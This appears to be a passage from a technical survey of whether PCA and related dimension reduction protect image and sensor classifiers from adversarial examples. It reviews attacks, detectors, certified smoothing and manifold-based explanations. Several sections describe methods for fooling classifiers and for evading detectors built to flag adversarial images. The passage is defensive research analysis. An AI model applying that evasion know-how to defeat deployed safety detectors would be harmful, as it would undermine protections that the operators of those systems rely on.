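PCA helped or harmed the network depending on the number of components, but the two measures give conflicting results for 11 and 18 components. By the first measure, 18 components helped and 11 did harm, while the second shows the reverse. Both results could be correct only if the attack on the 18-component network suddenly became far more successful between 0.76 and 0.80. This is unlikely, and according to the paper's text, 18 components did worse than 11 at all limits above 0.1. Swapping 0.76 and 0.40 would remove the conflict, so the table probably contains a mistake. The only safe conclusion is that 6 components made the network easier to fool.

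Alemany and Pissinou conclude that PCA helps when the number of components is close to the data's intrinsic dimension, which they put at 9 to 11. They argue that 18 components leave the attacker extra directions to use, while 6 discard too much of the data. The idea is reasonable, but three settings are very few for establishing a best value. Their estimates of the intrinsic dimension are also crude. They counted how many sensor channels were needed to reach about 91% of the variance and how many were needed for accuracy to level off, neither of which would show whether the data followed a curve.

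A more informative comparison, between a network given eleven principal components and one given eleven sensor channels, gets less emphasis in the paper. With the same number of inputs, the network with PCA was much more robust by both measures, even if the values 0.76 and 0.40 have been swapped. As in Al-Najjar and Megyeri's tests on images, the choice of directions mattered at least as much as their number.

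Other researchers cite this study for opposite conclusions. Haldar, Xing and colleagues cite it as evidence that reducing the dimension fails in practice. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) lists it among projection methods that "have worked well as heuristics". The study's mixed results give some support to both readings, but they provide very little evidence about images, because Alemany and Pissinou trained no image classifier. They did plot 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 beside their sensor data. They argued from how the classes clustered that the sensor data lie somewhere between the two, but that is a weak basis for applying the results to images.

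The sensor data also have few spare dimensions to remove. They have 22 inputs and an intrinsic dimension of about 9, so the dimension gap is at most about 13, compared with more than 600 for MNIST. Even if unused dimensions cause vulnerability, removing so few would probably not improve robustness much, so the lack of a large gain on this dataset is only weak evidence against the redundancy explanation.

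### Colour photographs

A direct test would train the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with and without PCA, then run a strong multi-step attack on both versions, differentiating through the projection in the PCA version. There appears to be no published test of this kind that reports results for several numbers of components, and none at all for vision transformers.

Recent work does not fill this gap. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* leaves larger architectures to future work, and *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* did not test PCA on colour images. *The Dimension Effect on Adversarial Learning Phenomena* (Leibovitz, 2020) trained convolutional networks on colour photographs after applying PCA, which in one case more than doubled accuracy under attack. But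 Leibovitz computed the adversarial images on the network without PCA, so this was a transfer attack, not a white-box attack.

Some researchers treat the question as settled. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) cites earlier work to claim that Bhagoji's defence fails against white-box attacks. It adds that reducing the dimension would harm image classifiers because they need detailed information. But in Prach and Lampert's experiment, a standard network lost only three points of accuracy when CIFAR-10 was reduced to 512 components, so information loss alone is not a good reason to skip the test.

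A better reason to expect little from PCA on CIFAR-10 is that a person would hardly notice the attack's changes even if PCA tripled the distortion, as it nearly did for the fully connected network on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's mean distortion for an undefended CIFAR-10 network was 0.169, and tripling it gives about 0.5. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is a change of about 0.009 per value, or just over 2/255.

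Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) came closest to a white-box test on ImageNet-style photographs, in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*. They used Inception-v3, a large pretrained convolutional network, and 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They applied PCA to each photograph separately. One version treated each row of pixels as a data point and kept 36 components per colour channel. Another cut the photograph into patches of 13 by 13 pixels and kept 13 components. They didn't retrain the network on the altered photographs.

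Even without an attack, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.6% to 79.6% with the first version and to 73.0% with patches, while JPEG compression lowered it only to 88.3%. Retraining might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, as it did in the MNIST experiments.

Shaham and colleagues then ran two white-box attacks, both variants of FGSM. One filtered the gradient through the defence before taking its sign. The other computed the gradient at the filtered photograph and treated the filter as if it changed nothing. JPEG compression worked better than all the other defences, including both kinds of PCA, under both attacks.

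Neither attack is strong, because each takes only one step. Taking the sign of a filtered gradient also puts back some of what the filter removed, which wastes part of the perturbation. The results therefore probably overstate the robustness of every defence in the comparison. More importantly, each photograph had its own principal components, so the experiment did not remove directions that the dataset as a whole leaves unused. It shows that PCA is a poor filter to add to an already trained network, but not how well training a network on a smaller subspace would work.

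Certificates give better evidence than such attacks. Prach and Lampert's certified results on CIFAR-10 nearly repeat the fixed-architecture test on photographs. They also show no gain from PCA, although the network was convolutional and already built to be robust.

Awasthi and colleagues found a gain from combining PCA with randomized smoothing on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ResNet-32, a standard 32-layer convolutional network. Much of the improvement comes from adding less noise in total. Ordinary smoothing adds noise with standard deviation σ in each of the image's 3,072 directions, for a total length of about σ√3,072. Awasthi and colleagues kept 600 directions, 200 per colour channel, and used noise of λσ√(3,072/600) in each, where λ is a number they chose. The total length is then about λσ√3,072. With λ = 0.5, close to the values that worked well, each remaining direction gets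 13% more noise than in ordinary smoothing, but the image as a whole gets half as much. A network without smoothing has no added noise to reduce, so it would not share this gain.

Pfrommer and colleagues also combined project-and-reconstruct with smoothing, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They add the noise after the projection, which guarantees robustness to perturbations up to some radius R within the retained subspace. The classifier ignores everything perpendicular to that subspace, so the guarantee covers perturbations of any size in those directions. The certified region is a kind of cylinder, {δ : ‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R}, where the columns of U are the leading components. They compare defences by how much volume each certified region has within the range of possible images, and report volumes many orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods.

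Volume is a misleading measure of protection against small perturbations. A cylinder with R = 0.25 can have a far larger volume than a ball of radius 0.5 because it extends so far in the discarded directions. But an attacker with an l2 limit of 0.3 can leave the cylinder by moving along a leading component, and can't leave the ball. Only R matters against that attacker, and discarding dimensions does not by itself increase R.

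The same paper does show that the directions PCA discards can make a classifier vulnerable. Pfrommer and colleagues successfully attacked classifiers that had no projection step by perturbing images along low-variance components that contributed nothing to accuracy. PCA provably blocks those attacks, but not attacks along the components it keeps.

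## Tests where the attacker does not know of the projection

Pfrommer and colleagues aimed their attacks at low-variance components. Researchers noticed early on that standard attacks also perturb these components, though they are not designed to. This observation inspired many of the PCA defences, as well as detectors that try to flag adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* still cited the observation in 2025. Most tests of these defences and detectors use attackers who know the network but not the defence.

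### Unusual weight on low-variance components

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, projected each image onto the principal components of the training set and divided each coefficient by the standard deviation of that component:

zᵢ = vᵢᵀ(x − x̄) / √λᵢ

After this whitening, adversarial images had much larger coefficients than ordinary ones in the last components. The detector therefore scores each image by the variance of its last coefficients. These coefficients start at the 700th component for MNIST, the 2,500th for CIFAR-10 and the 10,000th for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

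Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the AUROC, which is how often a random adversarial image scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was 100% for FGSM on all three datasets. For an attack that takes many small steps, it was 100% on MNIST and between 92% and 93% on the other two.

These figures don't show that attacks favour low-variance components. Random noise moves an image by about the same amount a along every component, which changes the i-th whitened coefficient by a/√λᵢ. This change is largest along the components where images vary least, so the detector should also flag strong random noise.

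Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*. They compared FGSM perturbations with random noise on CIFAR-10, at sizes from 1/255 to 8/255, and found that FGSM moved images further along the lowest-variance component. Attacks therefore seem to favour low-variance directions, but they may not need them.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty to the attack that kept an image's score within one standard deviation of the average for ordinary images. The attack failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Carlini and Wagner later evaded the detector by changing only the leading components. The earlier attack had therefore missed adversarial examples that could evade the detector, and its failure was weak evidence that the detector could resist an informed attacker.

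### Border pixels

Carlini and Wagner also looked for the cause of the difference by computing the average absolute coefficient of each component for ordinary MNIST digits and for adversarial ones from their own attack. The averages matched on the leading components and differed clearly on the last ones, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had found.

On MNIST the difference came from the black border, whose pixels make up most of the last 74 components. A typical attack changes those pixels slightly, and whitening then magnifies the change. If a component has a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁴, moving an image by 0.01 along it changes the whitened coefficient by 10¹². This probably explains why every FGSM digit in Hendrycks and Gimpel's results scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for ordinary digits.

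The border comes from the way MNIST was made, with each digit centred on a black background, and provides little evidence about adversarial examples in general. An attacker who knows about the detector could leave the border unchanged.

CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary and adversarial ones. This seems to contradict Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose detector had an AUROC of at least 92.8% on the same dataset. Differences in perturbation size probably explain most of the disagreement.

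In Prach and Lampert's breakdown, the last 1,024 components of CIFAR-10 hold about 0.02% of the variance. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, an image's coefficient along each of these components has a standard deviation of roughly 0.006. Hendrycks and Gimpel's FGSM attack changed every value by 10/255, for an l2 size of about 2.2. Spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, this moves an image by 0.039 along each, more than six times the natural variation. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had a mean l2 size of only 0.169 on an undefended network, or 0.003 along each direction if spread evenly. That would raise the average size of the coefficients along the last components by about 12%, which is easy to miss.

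Cheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Adversarial CIFAR-10 images made with PGD at 8/255 stood out clearly in the lowest-variance components and not at all in the leading ones. Their detector combined the 32 lowest-variance components with a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the image. Its AUROC was 100% for PGD, 94% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 85% for DeepFool, the last two of which look for a minimal perturbation. A detector that used the 32 leading components did no better than guessing against any of the three attacks.

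PCA can also be applied inside the network. Li and Li ran it on the outputs of hidden convolutional layers and trained a series of linear classifiers to detect adversarial images. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial images from an older attack with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on examples from their own attack, which they had not adapted to evade it, and got much worse results. The first classifier caught 62% of adversarial images on MNIST while wrongly flagging 37% of ordinary ones, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 56% and 40%.

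### Removing components from a single image

Another kind of detector relies on adversarial examples being unstable. In *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020) add random noise to an image's low-variance components and check whether the label changes. An image just across the decision boundary should change label more easily than an ordinary one. They keep the low-variance components because these may contain useful information.

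In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2020), Jere, Herbig and colleagues remove principal components from an image until its label changes. They wanted a method that works on ImageNet, where the covariance matrix for the whole dataset would have more than 22 billion entries.

They therefore run PCA on each photograph separately. A photograph with 224 rows becomes a small dataset of 224 points, each with 672 numbers (224 pixels in three colours). The components are patterns that the rows share. If X is the photograph as a 224 × 672 matrix and the columns of Wₖ are its k leading components, the reconstruction is

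Xₖ = X Wₖ Wₖᵀ

The procedure has three steps:

1. Classify the full photograph and note the label.
2. Remove the component with the least variance, reconstruct the photograph and classify it again.
3. Repeat until the label changes, then record how many components were left (k) and the network's probability for the original label at about that point (p).

Adversarial and ordinary photographs tended to have different values of k and p. Jere and colleagues tested three networks against three attacks: Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time. For each of the nine combinations of network and attack, they used 100 adversarial photographs and 128 ordinary ones. A classifier that received only k and p was right 94.81% of the time on average. When they trained it on one combination and tested it on the others, it was right 93.36% of the time.

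They describe their attacker as white-box, but the attacks use only the network's gradients and ignore the detector. They also cite Carlini and Wagner's paper as showing that PCA is an effective defence on small datasets, which is nearly the opposite of its conclusion.

Row-by-row PCA chooses new directions for each photograph after the attacker has altered it. Like the per-photograph filters that Shaham and colleagues tested, it therefore doesn't delete the dimensions that the dataset leaves unused. A picture that is black except for one pixel needs only a single component, so a change to any pixel can survive in at least some pictures.

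### A replication with 500 photographs

Gupte and colleagues found the original results "highly optimistic" and lacking in experimental detail, so they repeated the test in a 2022 memo. They used 500 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of ten classes, and two pretrained networks that still chose among all 1,000 classes. Most of the results come from ResNet-18. They trained a detector on the values of k and p from 400 photographs and tested whether it could recognise adversarial versions of the other 100.

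They also turned the detector into a defence. Once the detector flags a photograph, the defence removes components one at a time and outputs the first label that differs from its original label. There is no obvious reason why this new label should be correct, since the classifier could switch to any of 998 other wrong labels.

A baseline rule without PCA outputs the label with the second-highest score on the full photograph. In the table, ε is the l∞ limit for FGSM and PGD, and a separate setting for DeepFool. The detection column gives the accuracy of a small neural network, the better of two detectors.

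| Attack | ε | Detection accuracy | Right label from second-highest score | Right label after removing components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | – | 99.0% | 96.4% | 100% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 82.5% | 10.2% | 55.5% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 77.0% | 0.6% | 37.6% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 86.0% | 8.8% | 46.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 85.0% | 6.6% | 41.9% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 72.0% | 6.4% | 28.1% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 70.5% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
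| FGSM | 0.5 | 84.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the rule recovered all of the labels with PCA and 96.4% without it, so PCA added only 3.6 percentage points. The gap was wider on the second network, VGG-11, where the rule recovered 83.4% with PCA and 71.6% without.

The PGD results are more informative about PCA. At ε = 0.05, the right label had the second-highest score in only 0.6% of photographs, but it was the first new label to appear in 37.6% as components were removed. Removing them must have undone much of the perturbation's effect. Gupte and colleagues didn't compare PCA with blurring or another simple filter, so the benefit may not be specific to PCA.

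A defence can detect an attack without being able to undo it. The detector reached 84% accuracy against FGSM with ε = 0.5, but the defence almost never recovered the right label.

The success rates cover only adversarial photographs. If the detector wrongly flags an ordinary photograph that the network had classified correctly, the defence always replaces the correct label with a wrong one. With detection accuracy between 70% and 86% for most attacks, this could happen often. The memo doesn't report the whole system's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

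### Why minimal perturbations are easy to undo

In its basic form, the Carlini-Wagner attack stops as soon as the wrong label scores highest. The right label usually scores nearly as high, so almost any disturbance that weakens the perturbation restores the correct classification.

Suppose that the right label's lead over the wrong one shrinks in proportion to the perturbation. Let M be the lead on the original image and s the size of the perturbation, as a multiple of the smallest one that works. The lead after the attack is M(1 − s), which is negative when s is above 1. If a filter removes a share r of the perturbation's effect and changes nothing else, the lead becomes

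M(1 − s(1 − r))

The classifier returns to the right label when r, the fraction of the perturbation's effect that the filter removes, is greater than 1 − 1/s, where s is the perturbation's size divided by the minimum size needed to change the label. If the perturbation is 1% larger than necessary, removing 1% of its effect is enough. The filter has to remove more than half the effect if the perturbation is twice as large as necessary, and more than 90% if it is ten times as large.

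JPEG compression also helps less against larger perturbations. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked an ImageNet network with FGSM and then compressed the altered photographs. Without an attack, the network was 58% accurate. At a perturbation size of 1/255, compression raised accuracy from 23% to 48%. At 10/255, compression raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%.

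They also ran a control that Gupte and colleagues did not. They took the changes that compression had made to each photograph, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the adversarial photograph. Accuracy at 1/255 fell from 23% with compression to 7% with the shuffled changes, so compression does more than disturb the image at random. Random disturbance might well be enough against Carlini-Wagner examples, which are far easier to disrupt.

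Perturbation size doesn't fully explain the results in the memo's table. PGD with ε = 0.05 was easier to undo than FGSM with ε = 0.03, although it allowed larger changes. Gupte and colleagues found that FGSM shifts the scores of many labels at once. When the first wrong label no longer has the highest score, another wrong label may have it instead.

An attacker can also make Carlini-Wagner examples harder to undo without knowing about the defence. The attack has a confidence setting, κ, which sets the margin by which the wrong label must lead. In the memo's plots the wrong label is only just ahead, so κ was probably zero. When Carlini and Wagner raised κ in a transfer attack between two detectors on MNIST, the success rate rose from 84% to 98%, and the mean distortion rose by 28%. *DNNShield* (2022) gives an example in which the network's confidence in the wrong label nearly tripled while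 the change to the photograph stayed invisible. Results for minimal perturbations therefore overstate the protection, even against an attacker who does not know of the defence.

### What an informed attacker could do

A projection weakens the perturbation of an attacker who does not know of it, much as it weakens random noise. An informed attacker can look for a perturbation that the projection does not remove, which is why the informed attacker in Bhagoji's tests needed a much smaller perturbation than the unaware one.

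Hendrycks and Gimpel found that slightly blurring the squared pixel values often removed the effect of an attack on CIFAR-10. But an attacker who anticipated the blur needed an l2 perturbation only 35% larger on average to overcome it.

Nobody appears to have published an informed attack on the memo's defence, though Gupte and colleagues suspect that one would succeed. The attacker could look for a perturbation whose wrong label survives the removal of most components, so that k and p look ordinary. It may be even easier to make the defence cause the error, because it changes the label of every photograph it flags. An attacker could alter a photograph just enough to trigger the detector without changing the network's correct label, and the defence would then replace that label with a wrong one.

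Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020) came closest to testing per-image reduction against an informed attacker, in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*. They simplified each colour channel of the training images with a method closely related to row-by-row PCA, trained ResNet-50 networks on the results, and attacked them with 20 steps of targeted PGD at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, keeping five components lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.93% to 99.27%. On ImageNet, keeping 30 lowered it from 95.87% to 73.19%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 78.35% to 69.07%. The networks received full images during testing, so the experiment measures the effect of training on simplified images, not of placing a projection in front of the classifier.

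Simplifying the input may even help an attacker who knows about it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) links compression to smaller margins and more closely packed decision boundaries around an image.

Haldar and colleagues cite the 2022 memo as evidence that PCA fails in practice, but the memo reports that PCA succeeded completely against one attack and partially against the others. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of convolutional networks with and without a projection would have supported the claim much better.

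## Attacks confined to the leading components

Any attack that fools a classifier with PCA in front of it must change the image within the retained subspace, so adversarial examples exist there. The trials on such classifiers don't show why. The retained subspace may still contain directions that real images do not use, or the network may rely on fragile patterns in real images. Several groups have studied this by restricting the directions in which an attacker can change an image, mostly on networks without any projection.

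### Leading and trailing components

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran PCA separately on each class of CIFAR-10 photographs. They then attacked a large convolutional network with PGD, restricting each photograph's perturbation to the first or the last few hundred components of its class. The perturbation is δ = Aᵀz with ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε, where the rows of A are the permitted components. The components are perpendicular unit vectors, so δ has the same length as z. This gives the restricted and unrestricted attacks the same l2 limit, so their success rates can be compared.

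The network was 92.14% accurate without an attack. An unrestricted attack reduced its accuracy to 5.27%, an attack restricted to the first 500 principal components reduced it to 12%, and one restricted to the last 500 reduced it to 22%. The attack on the leading components was nearly as effective as the unrestricted one, although it used only about a sixth of the 3,072 dimensions.

Projecting images onto those 500 components before feeding them to this same network would have left every one of those perturbations intact. The network was also seriously vulnerable to perturbations in the trailing components. PCA would remove those, but robust accuracy would hardly improve because the network would still be vulnerable in the leading components. The experiment can't show what happens after retraining on projected images. The components of a single class also differ somewhat from those of the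 whole dataset.

The experiment did not include a control with 500 random directions. If the network were equally sensitive to every direction, any 500 of them would contain about 40% of the gradient's length (√(500/3,072)), which might be enough for a successful attack. The results show that the network is more vulnerable along the leading components than along the trailing ones, but not that it is more vulnerable along the leading components than along the 2,072 in between.

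The paper also doesn't clearly state the size limit for these attacks. It gives an l2 limit of 0.5 for adversarial training. If the same limit applies here, a person would hardly notice the changes.

The results for an adversarially trained network are harder to interpret. With 1,000 components, the reported robust accuracy is 58.74% against trailing-component attacks and 66.43% against leading-component attacks, the opposite of the order stated in the heading. Both figures are well below the 73.22% reported for an unrestricted attack. If the perturbation limits were equal, the unrestricted attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as the restricted ones, because it can use any perturbation that they can.

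Xiao and colleagues use "on-manifold" loosely for attacks along the leading components. Estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension are far below 500, so most of the 500 leading components probably lead away from the images near any given photograph.

Their theory suggests which of the retained directions an attacker would use. They model two classes as bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance and measure the loss by how improbable an input is under that model. The attacker pays a penalty L for the size of the perturbation. The best perturbation inside the first q components then raises the average loss by

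½ Σᵢ [(1 + 1/(Lλᵢ − 1))² − 1]

where the sum runs over those q components and L is large enough that every Lλᵢ exceeds 1. If Lλ is 2 for one component and 200 for another, the first contributes about 300 times as much. The damage therefore comes mainly from the retained components with the least variance, and dropping more components reduces it. This agrees with the algebra for linear classifiers and, like it, offers no guarantee for neural networks.

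### Low-frequency perturbations

For photographs, attacks on leading components closely resemble attacks on low spatial frequencies, which describe gradual changes across the image. High frequencies describe fine detail. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, represents an image as a sum of wave patterns at these different frequencies.

The leading principal components of photographs tend to be low-frequency patterns because the covariance between two pixels depends mainly on the distance and direction between them, not on where they lie in the picture. Apart from effects at the edges, a covariance matrix with this property has wave patterns as its eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the average power of the images at that frequency. In natural images this power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so a pattern with twice the frequency has a quarter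 of the variance and comes later in the ordering. The argument doesn't hold for MNIST, where every digit sits in the centre of a black background.

Attackers who can't see a network's gradients, and so must search by trial and error, were the first to favor low frequencies. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricts the noise to frequencies below a fraction r of the maximum along each image axis. Random low-frequency noise fooled networks far more often than ordinary random noise, and adversarial images were most common at around r = 1/8, which keeps 1/64 of the coefficients. If both kinds of noise have the same length, the networks must be more sensitive to a typical low-frequency direction than to a typical direction overall. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), another attack without gradients, still uses the technique, drawing its noise from 9,408 of an image's 150,528 frequency components.

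*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tests masks that keep the low, middle, high or a random selection of the frequencies in a perturbation. One low-frequency mask kept 18.3% of the components. Masking improved attacks on defended ImageNet networks only when it preserved the low frequencies, so the improvement did not come only from having fewer dimensions, which makes almost any search easier. However, the low-frequency perturbations were visible at the competition's l∞ limit of 16/255.

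Perturbations computed from low-frequency gradients don't stay entirely inside the low-frequency subspace under an l∞ limit. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that taking the sign of a smooth gradient adds high frequencies, because it replaces gradual changes with abrupt steps. Under an l2 limit, the perturbations remain inside the subspace. PCA keeps low frequencies, so it would weaken an l∞ attack of this kind somewhat but leave an l2 version almost intact.

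### Perturbations from an image generator

A flat subspace only roughly approximates the set of real images, which is probably curved. Xiao and colleagues' second attack uses an image generator G to follow the curve. The attack converts an image to a short code, changes the code by at most ε, and turns the result back into an image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. For ImageNet, it was StyleGAN, a more powerful generator.

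| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under PGD on pixels | Accuracy under PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. The table doesn't support this for ordinary networks on MNIST or ImageNet, and the columns for the two attacks are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the off-manifold attack could change each pixel value by 8/255, while the on-manifold attack could change the generator's code by 0.1, and a small change in the code can produce a large change in the image. The CIFAR-10 generator also produced blurry images. Without accuracy figures for unattacked images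 passed through the generator, readers can't tell how many of the errors were due to blur.

One clear result from the adversarially trained networks is that training against small pixel changes doesn't protect a network from changes along the generator's output. PCA probably wouldn't either, because on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the average generator perturbation lay mainly along the leading components, which PCA keeps.

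Stutz, Hein and Schiele had already argued that an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary generalization error, in which the classifier mislabels an image that the data could have contained. They too approximated the manifold with generators, one for each class, so that moving along it should not change an image's true label. They treated small pixel perturbations as a separate problem because these leave the manifold.

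One of Xiao and colleagues' training experiments fits this reading. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations restricted to the 100 leading components. This corrected mistakes along the directions in which images vary and raised test accuracy on unperturbed images to 96.17%, the highest for any subspace they tried, but it did not make the network robust to unrestricted attacks.

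Poor generalization can explain these failures even though the ordinary MNIST network misclassified only 1.2% of test images and the generator attack fooled it on almost 90%. An attacker searches for errors, and a classifier with few errors can still have one near almost every image, as Gilmer and colleagues showed with their spheres. The search was also wide, since the attacker could change the code by 1 on MNIST, and a variational autoencoder's codes typically vary by about 1 in each coordinate.

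### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) argues that small adversarial perturbations point almost straight off the image manifold. In this model, the images form a thin sheet in pixel space. Early in training, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the whole sheet. It then slowly forms shallow dimples so that it passes, for example, just below the cats and just above the dogs. This is easier than crossing the sheet between every cluster of cats and every cluster of dogs.

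In this model, every image has a boundary just above or below it, and the attacker only has to push the image across. The perturbation looks like noise rather than a dog because it is perpendicular to the direction that leads toward real dog images. Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in two- and three-dimensional examples. On CIFAR-10 they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the data, then stopped falling.

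To test the model on images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder. They changed each entry of an image's code slightly and recorded how the decoded image moved. Those movements span a flat patch of the manifold near the image. They then ran three versions of PGD, one unrestricted, one confined to the patch, and one confined to directions perpendicular to it. They used aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and goldfish and white sharks from ImageNet.

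In the table, the last three columns give the l2 size of the perturbation needed, relative to an unrestricted attack.

| Dataset | Dimensions of the patch | On-manifold, if all directions mattered equally | On-manifold, measured | Off-manifold, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

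An attacker confined to on-manifold directions needs a perturbation about four to six times larger than an unrestricted attacker does, whereas one confined to off-manifold directions needs one that is barely larger. Most of this difference comes from the number of directions available to each attacker, so it is not strong evidence that the networks are especially fragile off the manifold. If a network is roughly linear near an image and equally sensitive in all n directions, confining the attacker to k of them multiplies the required perturbation by √(n/k). The measured factor exceeds √(n/k) only for CIFAR-10. For MNIST it is about half of √(n/k), so that network was more sensitive to an average on-manifold direction than to an average direction overall.

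The experiment is still encouraging for dimension reduction in general. If a method could remove exactly the off-manifold directions and leave the network otherwise unchanged, the CIFAR-10 attacker would need an l2 perturbation of 1.87 instead of 0.30. The on-manifold changes also began to look meaningful to people. One opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, and another coloured the grass around an aeroplane blue, like the sea around a ship.

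However, the patches may not match the real manifold well. The average CIFAR-10 photograph was 7.88 away from its reconstruction, about 26 times the size of the unrestricted perturbation. The mean squared error in the same paper implies a much smaller distance, about 0.55, but even that is larger than the perturbation, so the photographs were farther from the autoencoder's manifold than the attack moved them.

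### Whether the findings conflict

Xiao and colleagues report that on-manifold attacks are more effective, while Shamir and colleagues report that such attacks need much larger perturbations. Both can be true of the same network because Xiao's team compared 500 leading components with 500 trailing ones, whereas Shamir's team compared 128 directions with the other 2,944. A network can be more sensitive to a typical leading component than to a typical trailing one, yet an attacker can still succeed with the smallest perturbation by combining thousands of weaker directions.

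The two groups also define the manifold differently. Shamir's is a local patch with 128 directions, which change from one photograph to the next. Xiao and colleagues use the 500 leading components, which are the same for every photograph in a class and so have to cover the directions of all those patches. Near any one photograph, the retained subspace therefore includes hundreds of directions that are off-manifold in Shamir's sense. Attacks along leading components could be using those directions, in which case PCA fails because it can't follow the manifold's curve. They could also be using on-manifold directions, which would be a second cause of vulnerability. Xiao and colleagues did not measure how much of their perturbations lay in each set of directions.

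Stutz and colleagues' position is compatible with both results. They agree with Shamir that the smallest perturbations leave the manifold, and they don't expect on-manifold errors to be as close to the original image. The remaining dispute is whether a network's errors along the manifold are close enough to matter once the other directions are removed.

### Non-robust features

The dimpled manifold model treats the attacker's directions as ones that real images do not use. A well-known experiment by Andrew Ilyas and co-workers at MIT in 2019 suggests otherwise. Shamir and colleagues describe a version with two classes, cats and guacamole:

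1. Train a network to tell cats from guacamole.
2. Perturb every cat until the network labels it guacamole, and every guacamole until the network labels it a cat.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images alone, using the wrong labels.

Every training image in the third step looks mislabeled to a person. Yet the new network classified many unperturbed test images correctly. The MIT group concluded that the perturbations contained non-robust features, patterns that do help predict an image's label. The new network learned to associate these patterns with "cat", and photos of real cats contain them too.

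If so, the fragile directions are ones along which real images vary, and that variation helps predict the class. PCA would remove such a direction only if the variance along it were low enough, and the network might then lose accuracy, as in the trade-off for linear classifiers.

Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each guacamole up by 2ε. When the new network learns these shifted images, its boundary forms dimples of depth ε around them. This again puts the boundary ε below the original cats and ε above the original guacamole. The new network then classifies ordinary images correctly, even though they contain no non-robust features.

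This explanation is weakest on the depth of the dimples. A flat boundary at the height of the original images would also separate the shifted ones, and it would be twice as far from them. But every ordinary test image would lie exactly on that boundary, and the network could only guess its class. Shamir and colleagues did not measure where the new boundary runs, so non-robust features remain the simpler explanation. They say the two accounts need not contradict each other, since off-manifold directions may correspond to non-robust features.

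### Scoring each component

If some features are robust and others are not, it should be possible to sort principal components the same way. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) tried this with a linear classifier in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. They kept 2,500 components of CIFAR-10 to tell cars from trucks, and 500 components of Fashion-MNIST to tell odd-numbered classes from even-numbered ones. They scored each component by its total contribution to the correct answer on the training images, minus a penalty for the attack. They called components that scored above a cutoff robust, and let an attacker use either those or the rest.

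| Components the attacker could change | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| Robust only | 22.30% | 4.27% |
| Non-robust only | 26.45% | 5.95% |
| All | 26.45% | 6.35% |

Nearly all the damage came from the non-robust group, partly because Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoff by hand so that the non-robust components would account for most of it. As printed, the formula also subtracts the same penalty from every component, so it ranks components only by how much they help.

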